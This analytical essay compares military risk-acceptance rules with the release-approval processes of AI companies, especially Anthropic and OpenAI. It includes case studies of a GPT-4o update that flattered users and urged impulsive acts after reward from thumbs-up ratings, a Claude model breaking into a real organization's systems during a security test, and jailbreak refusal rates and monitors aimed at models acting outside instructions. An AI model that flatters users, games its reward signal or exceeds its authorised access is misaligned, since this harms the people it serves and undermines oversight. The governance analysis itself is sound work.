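On September 2, 2006, the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The review concluded that the most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refueling and ignited on the hot-air duct. It said that a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". FlightGlobal reported that the RAF kept refueling Nimrods in flight after the loss of XV230, until another one had a major fuel leak and diverted to Kandahar in November 2007.

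The review found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. It criticized ten individuals: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of the military's logistics organization. It included the logistics chiefs because they had overseen years of reorganization and a drive to cut costs by 20%, despite a 1998 report warning of a conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of an old aircraft. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that his team had made mistakes in assessing the hazards, according to Army Technology.

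On paper, someone was responsible for the Nimrod's risk. The project team could have refused to accept BAE's unfinished work, and its leader had the rank to insist. The arrangement failed because the people who signed did not know the evidence or how much of it was missing. The review also faulted the team for involving the aircraft's operators too little, which left the crews with little say. The safety case was a record with a date on it, but after a duct ruptured in 2004, no one reconsidered the risk of fire in time.

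### What a duty holder owes

Haddon-Cave wanted a system in which particular people owned the risk to life. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations. They included an independent airworthiness authority and "an entirely new Duty Holder structure".

In British military aviation, a duty holder is a commander who is personally responsible for the risk to life from the flying under his or her command. There are three levels of duty holder. The commander of an air station typically holds the duty for daily flying, a more senior officer holds it for a larger group of aircraft, and the head of the service holds it at the highest level. Each must keep the risk tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of any further step would far outweigh the safety it added.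 A duty holder who can't do that must take the problem to the next level up or stop the flying.

A US acceptance authority decides about one hazard at a time, while a British duty holder answers for a whole activity for as long as it continues. If an American official accepted the fire risk from the drones with fire-prone batteries in March and moved to another post in June, the acceptance would stand. A British duty holder for the same drones would remain responsible for the fire risk even after accepting it, along with risks from tired crews and missing spare parts, until handing all of them to a named successor. The duty holder is also the person who runs the flying, whereas the standard American ladder relies on acquisition officials.

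This arrangement is better suited to dangers that grow slowly or that everyone has stopped noticing, because the duty holder has to keep asking whether the flying is safe enough. But the duty holder depends on engineers for the facts, since a station commander cannot personally inspect the fuel system of a 37-year-old aircraft. A duty holder who had received the Nimrod safety case in 2005 would have read that the fire risk was tolerable. Haddon-Cave addressed this problem in separate recommendations that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and more relevant.

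### The LUCAS attack drone

The Pentagon has since fielded a weapon on a timetable closer to that of 1982. LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a small drone that flies to a target and explodes. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, modeled it on Iran's Shahed drone, and each costs about $35,000. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025. On December 3, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that the new Task Force Scorpion Strike had already formed a squadron of them in the region. Later that month a Navy ship launched one at sea, and at the end of February 2026 the command said it was using such drones in combat against Iran.

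The need for the drone was clear, since Iran and Russia had shown how cheap drones could exhaust expensive defenses. There is little public evidence about its safety. A drone of this kind could injure the people who launch it, explode in storage, or lose its way and hit the wrong place. The announcement of the squadron described the drone's long range and ability to operate autonomously but gave no test results on these hazards.

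It also named the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, and said that special operations personnel would lead the task force, but it did not name anyone who had accepted the drone's risks. Cooper would not have accepted them just by commanding the troops who use it. If LUCAS went through the urgent route, the name should be in the milestone decision authority's memorandum; otherwise, it could be in a different file.

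Secrecy may justify withholding such a document from the public while the weapon is in combat, and someone may have signed one even if a press release doesn't mention it. Outsiders therefore can't answer most of the five questions about LUCAS. An inspector general or a congressional committee could start by asking for the memorandum, who signed it and when it must be reviewed.

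## Who may approve a release at the AI companies

An AI company writes its own rules on who may accept the risk of a release, and it can change them quickly. The US military has used the same system safety standard since 2012, whereas Anthropic put five versions of its safety framework into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anyone asking who was responsible for a release needs the version that was in force on the release date.

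### Two executives decide at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 8, centers on a risk report that covers all of the company's public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The report and this feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decisions on release and further development.

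Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to recommend for or against a release, though specialists can describe a danger and their colleagues can object. The Navy's process leaves more of a record, because a program manager who rejects the explosives board's advice has to find an official to accept the risk. Anthropic's executives must at least pass the internal feedback on to Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a strong objection would reach people who could ask about it.

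The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve the report, so the officer can presumably block a release that the chief executive wants. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them and no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer. The officer's veto is weaker if the chief executive can replace the officer.

The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks whether it has enough resources, reviews major contracts against it and handles reports that someone has broken it. The Army's portfolio executives have a similar mix of roles. As a remedy, Anthropic gives staff a second route for complaints, through an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. The board also gets quarterly updates on all such reports, substantiated or not.

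The executives promptly send the decision to the board and the trust, along with the risk report and the feedback. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received it, but as the company grew, it decided that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely. The public gets a redacted version that shows where each redaction is.

The policy does not expressly allow the board or the trust to reverse the decision. Both have indirect power, since directors can normally overrule or replace a chief executive, and the trust helps choose the directors. Since April 2026 the trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, but a release could go ahead in that time.

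### When the board and the trust must approve

The board and the trust have a real veto only when marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward. Arguments from marginal risk deserve extra scrutiny because small increases add up. In a hypothetical case, other companies' models already create a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a new release would raise it to 2.1%. The developer can truthfully say it adds only a tenth of a percentage point, but if ten developers each add that much, the chance reaches 3%. Each release may look reasonable to the company making it, which is a good reason to ask someone outside management to agree.

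Anthropic must explain itself in more cases than it must seek approval. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies even partly on marginal risk, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and state what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust become involved only if the reliance is "major", in which case two executives lose the final say. One of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes judgment calls about the policy's meaning and so helps determine whether the reliance is major.

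The veto also depends on how the executives justify a release. They could concede that a model poses a high absolute risk but argue that its benefits justify releasing it, without much reference to competitors. The board and the trust would learn of that decision but would not have to approve it.

### How often Anthropic must look again

The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after one report's cutoff might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months.

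Anthropic fills some of that gap with a separate analysis, which it must publish when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed. The 30-day deadline described in the opening section covers certain models in internal use. The analysis of an upgrade that the company doesn't consider significantly more capable can wait for the next report.

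The rule on board approval does not clearly cover these separate analyses. Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model two months after its last risk report, mainly because competitors already offer something as dangerous. The policy requires the board and the trust to approve "the Risk Report", but the next one might be four months away. They should approve the new model's analysis before release, and the policy would be clearer if it required that.

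In each new risk report, the company must also explain how it decided to use certain models internally since the last report, and whether those decisions still appear reasonable given what it has learned. It must disclose noteworthy changes to the safeguards it had described, including temporary ones. British officials never had to do anything like this for the Snatch Land Rover. But the executives approve a report on many models at once, and they don't have to sign again for an older model whose risk has grown.

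### Why Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments

Anthropic's first safety framework dates from September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, until it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the framework in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the first.

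Its main argument is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits this had not happened when it changed the policy, but it considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard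 that would be affordable to copy, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a model whose only severe danger is helping someone make a biological weapon. For that danger, the company intends to maintain or improve its current protections, which include automated filters and access controls. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in cases its promises don't cover, but this too is only a statement of intent. The conditions on the promises are also hard to check, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether the promises apply.

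Chris Painter, policy director at the testing organization METR, told Time magazine that he found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. The history of one threshold gives some support to that worry. The 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that this was becoming harder to show. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold.

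The present threshold is much higher. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the company's example, if models would normally become nine times better by one measure in a year, a doubled pace would make them 81 times better. The July revision clarified that the second test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other forces slow it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

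The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. The new policy has a separate category for models that could sabotage work inside an AI company, which covers much of what the old threshold was for. Strict thresholds also arguably encourage self-deception, because if crossing one forces a company to stop, the people judging the test results have a strong reason to find that the model fell short. Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous without halting, and its policy requires it to admit significant absolute risks even when its models add little to them.

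The competition argument doesn't support going as far as Anthropic did, though. A company that can't pause alone because of competition can still ask its directors to approve a release. Anthropic could have kept one unilateral promise, that the board and the trust must approve any release that falls short of the company's own recommendations for the industry. Getting their approval might take a few days, and a competitor would gain very little from the delay.

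### Who recommends and who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its rules on who may approve a release. In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) called the older document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was rewriting the older document by August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the April 2025 text still appears to govern who decides.

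Staff first put the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report. If a model reaches a dangerous threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well each protection works and what risk remains. It is less clear which staff do this now. OpenAI (2025) assigned a preparedness team to forecast and measure dangerous capabilities, but the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, as covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI disputes this account.

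The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. It can ask for deeper tests, recommend release, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release. The group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This instruction is reasonable when choosing between two equally good safeguards, but it may discourage the group from recommending a long delay.

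Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a designee makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", wording a military lawyer would recognize. Few documents in the industry name an acceptance authority so plainly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, therefore accepts the risk of a release unless he has designated someone else to decide.

The same appendix makes the advisers dependent on the person they advise. The chief executive or designee appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership chooses whether to reappoint them, so a member who often recommends delay could be gone within a year. The chair settles any question on which the group can't agree. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster" a release by declining to finish its review.

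The designation is another weak point because the framework doesn't require the chief executive to make it in writing, limit it to certain levels of risk or tell anyone about it. The Pentagon's urgent acquisition rules normally require delegations to be in writing. If a release caused serious harm, investigators at OpenAI might first have to establish whether Altman had made the decision. The company does promise to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

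OpenAI has since created stronger vetoes for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, proposes a structured argument for safety before any frontier run continues with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. Another employee must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research, any one of whom can stop the run.

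According to 卜, the guidelines also require a run to stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. Under the Air Force's 2015 procedure for aircraft, by contrast, a high risk was accepted for a while if nobody objected. The leader in charge of a run is also directly accountable for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, much as a British duty holder is accountable for flying.

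These guidelines cover training runs, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice in September. They let the head of safety stop a model's training, but nothing in Appendix B lets the same person stop its release. Perhaps OpenAI considers training more dangerous, since a model can cause harm inside the company before the release safeguards exist. But the public is exposed to the model only after the decision to release it.

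### When a competitor has already released something similar

Under its marginal risk rule, OpenAI may also reduce the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

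Fortune (2025) reported that, under this rule, OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The rule could allow this, although OpenAI would still have to keep better protections than the rival. Fortune added that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk, and that safety experts were divided over the changes.

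OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one way, because Anthropic can rely on marginal risk without showing that its safeguards are better than a competitor's. But at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group considers what other developers have released, and the chief executive or a designee decides as usual. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its executives are most tempted to justify a release by pointing to a competitor, and the company asks for approval from its board and trust, which are more independent.

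### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI (2023) introduced the Safety Advisory Group in a trial version of its framework in December 2023. Leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. The month before, the directors had dismissed the chief executive, Altman, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave, which showed how hard it can be for a board to overrule its chief executive.

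OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, the company turned it into an independent oversight committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release over safety concerns.

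Appendix B, written seven months later, describes a milder arrangement. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The full board may reverse a decision "where necessary". Leadership doesn't have to notify the committee or the board a set time before a release, so the board may be able to reverse the decision only after the model is out. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

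The committee's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to both. The committee stayed with the Foundation and can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Its chair may observe the corporation's board meetings but may not sit on the board. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

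A reader who relied on Appendix B alone would therefore underestimate the committee's power. The committee can stop a release, which Anthropic's policy does not let its board or the trust do outside marginal risk cases. But a release does not require the committee's consent, so to stop one it must learn of a problem and choose to act. In the US military, by contrast, a user representative can prevent the acceptance of a serious risk by not agreeing to it.

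### The 2026 framework and the Irish board

The Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable with a suitable safety margin, the company may approve further development, internal use or release. Its written justification draws on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts.

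The framework has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control over a model. It doesn't state how much residual risk is acceptable at each tier, which would be difficult to do honestly with so little data. The decision therefore rests on the judgment of the person making it, and the framework refers readers back to Appendix B for that person's identity.

The two documents don't cover the same dangers. The 2026 framework includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, whereas the older one has excluded persuasion since 2025. The newer one also covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people, while the older one covers harm to thousands. The power in Appendix B to accept "any residual risks" belongs to a process for the older document's three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves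 itself. The chief executive presumably accepts the other risks too, but the newer framework doesn't specify this.

For models covered by EU law, OpenAI must reconsider its reasoning if it has good grounds to think that more training, a riskier use of the model, a serious incident or anything else has seriously undermined that reasoning. This is closer to the military's rule on new hazards than anything in the 2025 framework, although OpenAI only has to update a report, and no named person has to accept the risk again.

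OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the official provider of its most capable models in the EU, and the subsidiary's directors oversee the models' severe risks "for EU purposes". Major changes to the framework also go to them, and to the Foundation's committee, for oversight. The framework doesn't describe a way for the Irish directors to block a release. Because their company is the provider, they might be able to refuse to offer a model in the EU, even if they couldn't stop its release in the United States. The directors would be wise to settle with headquarters whether they have this power before they need to use it.

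### Four other companies

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework also deal with severe risks. The table describes the 2025 versions, so readers making a decision now may want to check for later ones.

| Company | Who prepares the case | Who makes the final decision | Has the company published a named decision-maker? |
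|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff write a safety case for a model that reaches a dangerous threshold | A company governance body | No. The February 2025 version listed several internal councils as possibilities |
| Meta | Internal experts, with outside experts where appropriate | Senior-level decision-makers | No |
| xAI | Designated "risk owners" deal with particular risks | Not stated | No |
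| Microsoft | Staff submit their assessments with a recommendation | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Partly. It describes a group of officers but does not say which one decides |

Microsoft comes closest to OpenAI in stating clearly who may approve a release, but its executives can delegate the decision, so the published rule doesn't identify who made it. Microsoft's staff must also argue that a model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. At Google DeepMind, a council might judge better than one executive because its members can challenge each other. But if several councils could have decided, an outsider doesn't know which one to ask.

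All four companies may have internal documents that name someone, and a company can hold a person responsible without telling the public. An injured person or a regulator would have to obtain those documents to learn who it is.

### A model that tests cannot clear

Suppose a company has trained a model that may be able to replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. Expert teams using the model tried 12 times to complete a harmless stand-in for the hardest part of the work, and every attempt failed. By the method used earlier for the batteries, 12 failures in 12 attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 22%. A laboratory study would give a better answer but take four months, and the sales team wants to release the model next week.

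At Anthropic, the specialists would describe this uncertainty and the executives would decide how to interpret it. The policy has no rule that an unresolved threshold counts as crossed. The October 2024 version came closer to such a rule, because it required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. The company now has to discuss whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold. The executives could therefore reasonably conclude that it probably hasn't, and release it with the existing safeguards. They made much the same judgment about Claude Fable 5.1.

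Treating the threshold as crossed wouldn't force Anthropic to stop either. For such models, it plans to apply its present protections, or stronger ones, to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. The executives could release the model without delay unless they relied heavily on marginal risk. They would have to publish an analysis of the model if it was significantly more capable than earlier ones.

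The same results would create more obstacles to a release at OpenAI. The company has treated unresolved thresholds as crossed before, although it doesn't promise to do so every time. Its Safety Advisory Group could ask for the laboratory study. If the group treated the threshold as crossed, the model would be at the "Critical" level, the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels, and OpenAI would have to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. The chief executive could still reject the group's advice, and the Foundation's committee could stop the release.

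On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point. OpenAI paused only part of its development. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident. It delayed its largest planned run for longer but continued smaller-scale training. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, whereas it had previously monitored only some.

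OpenAI could argue that this satisfied the rule, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, but outsiders cannot check whether it has. The framework gives examples of safeguards for the lower "High" level but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and in mid-August 2026 it was still planning the update.

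On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and stated, with the words "we believe," that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It doesn't name the person who accepted the residual risk or give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Appendix B assigns that decision to Altman or a designee. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release two days later.

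### What the companies lack from the military ladder

The biggest gap in Anthropic's and OpenAI's approval processes is that the same office decides however great the risk, whereas greater risks in a weapon go to more senior officials. The chief executive is already the most senior manager, so the next level up would have to be the board. Anthropic goes to the board only when its argument depends on other companies, and OpenAI's rules never require board approval.

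Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs approval from anyone who represents the people at risk to release a model. Anthropic's trust comes closest, but in an ordinary release it can only ask questions afterwards. OpenAI's committee can intervene, and it also represents the mission of the organization that controls the company. A public representative with access to the evidence and a right to refuse would be a new kind of office, and someone would have to decide how to fill it.

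The companies also have no rule like the military's, which by default treats missing analysis of the most critical software as a high risk. Under such a rule, the release in the biological weapons example would need the board's approval until the laboratory study was finished. The executives could still argue that waiting four months would do more harm than good, but they would have to persuade the board.

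## AI releases that tested the rules

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023. For earlier models, it relied on a Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft, its largest investor, to review whether a model was safe enough to release. In 2022 and again in 2023, questions arose about whether someone had tried to bypass the board.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022, months before the public release. According to press accounts, the joint board had not reviewed the model first, and OpenAI's directors learned of the lapse from an employee rather than from Altman. The episode was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report on the trial.

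The small trial of GPT-4 probably endangered few people, and OpenAI began selling access to the model the following March. The lapse mattered more as a precedent, because a review that a partner can skip offers little protection against a more dangerous model. The press accounts don't identify anyone who accepted the risk of the trial, and the partnership makes it harder to determine who should have. When several US military services share a weapons program, officials from the lead service accept its risks. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's directors would have known whether to question Microsoft or their own chief executive.

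Tasha McCauley, who was a director at the time, testified in 2026 about concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to function. Helen Toner, another former director, testified about his candor and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Both women had voted to dismiss Altman, so they had an interest in defending that decision. But their complaint fits what happened in India, because directors can't object to a skipped review if nobody tells them about it.

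### The disputed review of GPT-4 Turbo

The second dispute is better documented because two former executives have testified about it under oath. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. In a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No," Peters reported in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*.

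Murati later checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to AI Directory. She made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, shortly before they dismissed Altman. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety board. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said he had once believed he knew whether Altman supported a review, but later realized that his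 knowledge was secondhand.

Sutskever's memo gave the directors a serious accusation about the review, with Murati's account of it but nothing from Kwon. Sutskever's testimony establishes that the accusation reached them but doesn't independently confirm it. Murati's testimony is much stronger evidence because she spoke to both Altman and Kwon. However, she was asked about her understanding, and her answer leaves open the possibility that Altman misunderstood a lawyer. Futurism's *Under Oath* was more cautious than the headlines about lying, reporting that Altman had "incorrectly" told her about the clearance.

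Whichever version is right, the safeguard at OpenAI depended on Murati's decision to call or send a message. The person who wanted the exemption was also the one reporting that somebody else had granted it. A written exemption would have settled the matter in minutes. A Pentagon official who waives a rule to speed up an urgent purchase must put the reason in writing, so a colleague can check that the waiver exists.

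Altman would no longer need a lawyer's opinion to bypass the Safety Advisory Group, because leadership may now decide without it. But the chief executive or a designee would have to make that choice openly as a decision about risk, and couldn't present it as a legal technicality.

The directors dismissed the chief executive rather than limiting their response to either release. Sutskever later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. A rule that every skipped review be reported to the directors within a day would have given them a narrower decision, such as whether to stop Microsoft's trial.

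### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal that rewarded the model for answers users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the flattery in check.

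Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried mostly about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

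OpenAI considered holding back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The testers' evidence was weak in some ways, since they couldn't quantify the problem or say exactly what it was. A company that stopped every release because an expert felt uneasy would release very little. But the user trial could not have resolved their concern. People enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model should get good ratings from users. OpenAI should have expected roughly the same ratings whether the testers were right or wrong, so the ratings gave it almost no reason to dismiss their doubts.

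The body armor waivers also began with conflicting results from two tests. Lt. Col. Patricio preferred the favorable laboratory's results, but he approved the vests under his own signature and wrote down what he was accepting. OpenAI published a more candid account of its reasoning than the Marine Corps did, but it attributed the decision only to "we," so a reader can't tell whether a product manager, a research leader or the chief executive overruled the testers.

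OpenAI's written framework gives final decisions to the chief executive or a designee, but it covers only severe dangers, so a change in the model's personality fell outside it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned people misusing the model, while OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress. The update could therefore meet every formal requirement without anyone having to accept the risk that it would encourage a person in distress.

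That risk was hard to see for any one user but could still be large in total. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed a hypothetical one in 100,000 of them, that would have been 5,000 people. OpenAI gave no count of those harmed. A trial with a small group can therefore miss a danger that matters across the whole user base, as with the fire-prone batteries spread over a fleet.

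The company did much better at revisiting the decision. Staff watched early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Marine Corps needed months to recall its vests and had trouble reading the labels on some of them. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can undo a release faster than almost any weapons program can. That makes a launch under uncertainty easier to defend, although withdrawing the model doesn't undo what it told people in the meantime.

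Afterwards OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and to block launches over problems with traits such as deception or personality, even when user ratings looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it hadn't announced this one beforehand. These changes give more weight to testers' concerns in future launches. But OpenAI did not say who would give the approval, so a worried tester still couldn't tell from the published rules whom to persuade.

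### Claude Mythos Preview and the later general release

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It offered the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. These organizations included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos was faster than Claude Opus 4.6 at finding software flaws and also good at exploiting them.

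Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make release decisions, so they probably made the decision to restrict Mythos, though press accounts credit the company. Identifying the decision-makers matters less here than it would for a risky launch, since few people ask who made a cautious choice. But a restricted release also imposes risk. Each partner that received Mythos was another place from which it could leak, and the people an attack would harm had no more say than they would have had in a general release.

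Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos within days. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. Tom's Hardware reported that a worker at a contractor had used existing access to reach the model and had then let colleagues in. The group was small and had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity work.

The damage seems to have been slight, but the decision had relied on Anthropic limiting the danger by choosing who could use Mythos, and for a while the company did not fully control that. If a weapon's safeguard failed in this way, the military's rules would call for a new acceptance of the greater risk. Anthropic might reasonably have decided to continue, because withdrawing Mythos would also have taken it away from defenders. A short signed decision to continue would have shown that someone had weighed the leak against the benefit.

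On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. This time it relied on safeguards within the service, including one that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company could argue for this release without contradicting its caution in April. It had to believe that the new safeguards would stop most dangerous uses once anyone could sign up, but it did not have to claim that the underlying model was less dangerous.

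Two months may not have been enough to establish that. Strangers test a public model's safeguards far harder than a few dozen partners do, and some keep trying for months. But the disadvantages of waiting grew as other developers caught up, and defenders outside the first group also needed the tool. The executives didn't know at least one relevant fact when they decided. Since April, a Claude model in a security test had been breaking into a real organization's systems or had already done so, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until late July.

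### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best documented of these releases. OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it delayed the release. It released the model on September 3 with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the evidence at length.

Some of that evidence conflicted. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Critical definition requires something close to a successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Irregular saw none. OpenAI's own specialists, however, saw Astra build working attacks against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI based its rating on the more alarming result, although a lower rating would have made the release easier to justify.

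The safeguards fall into several layers:

- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor.
- Automated monitors check conversations and block dangerous answers that get past the model's training.
- Other monitors look for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions, and can pause or end many of the tasks they flag.
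- Accounts that look risky get a more restrictive version, and vetted defenders can apply for a more permissive one.

The first layer would not be enough alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have about a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the test used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so the figure is only a guide. The other layers did well in trials. Four private companies tried to break the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found some, which it then worked to block.

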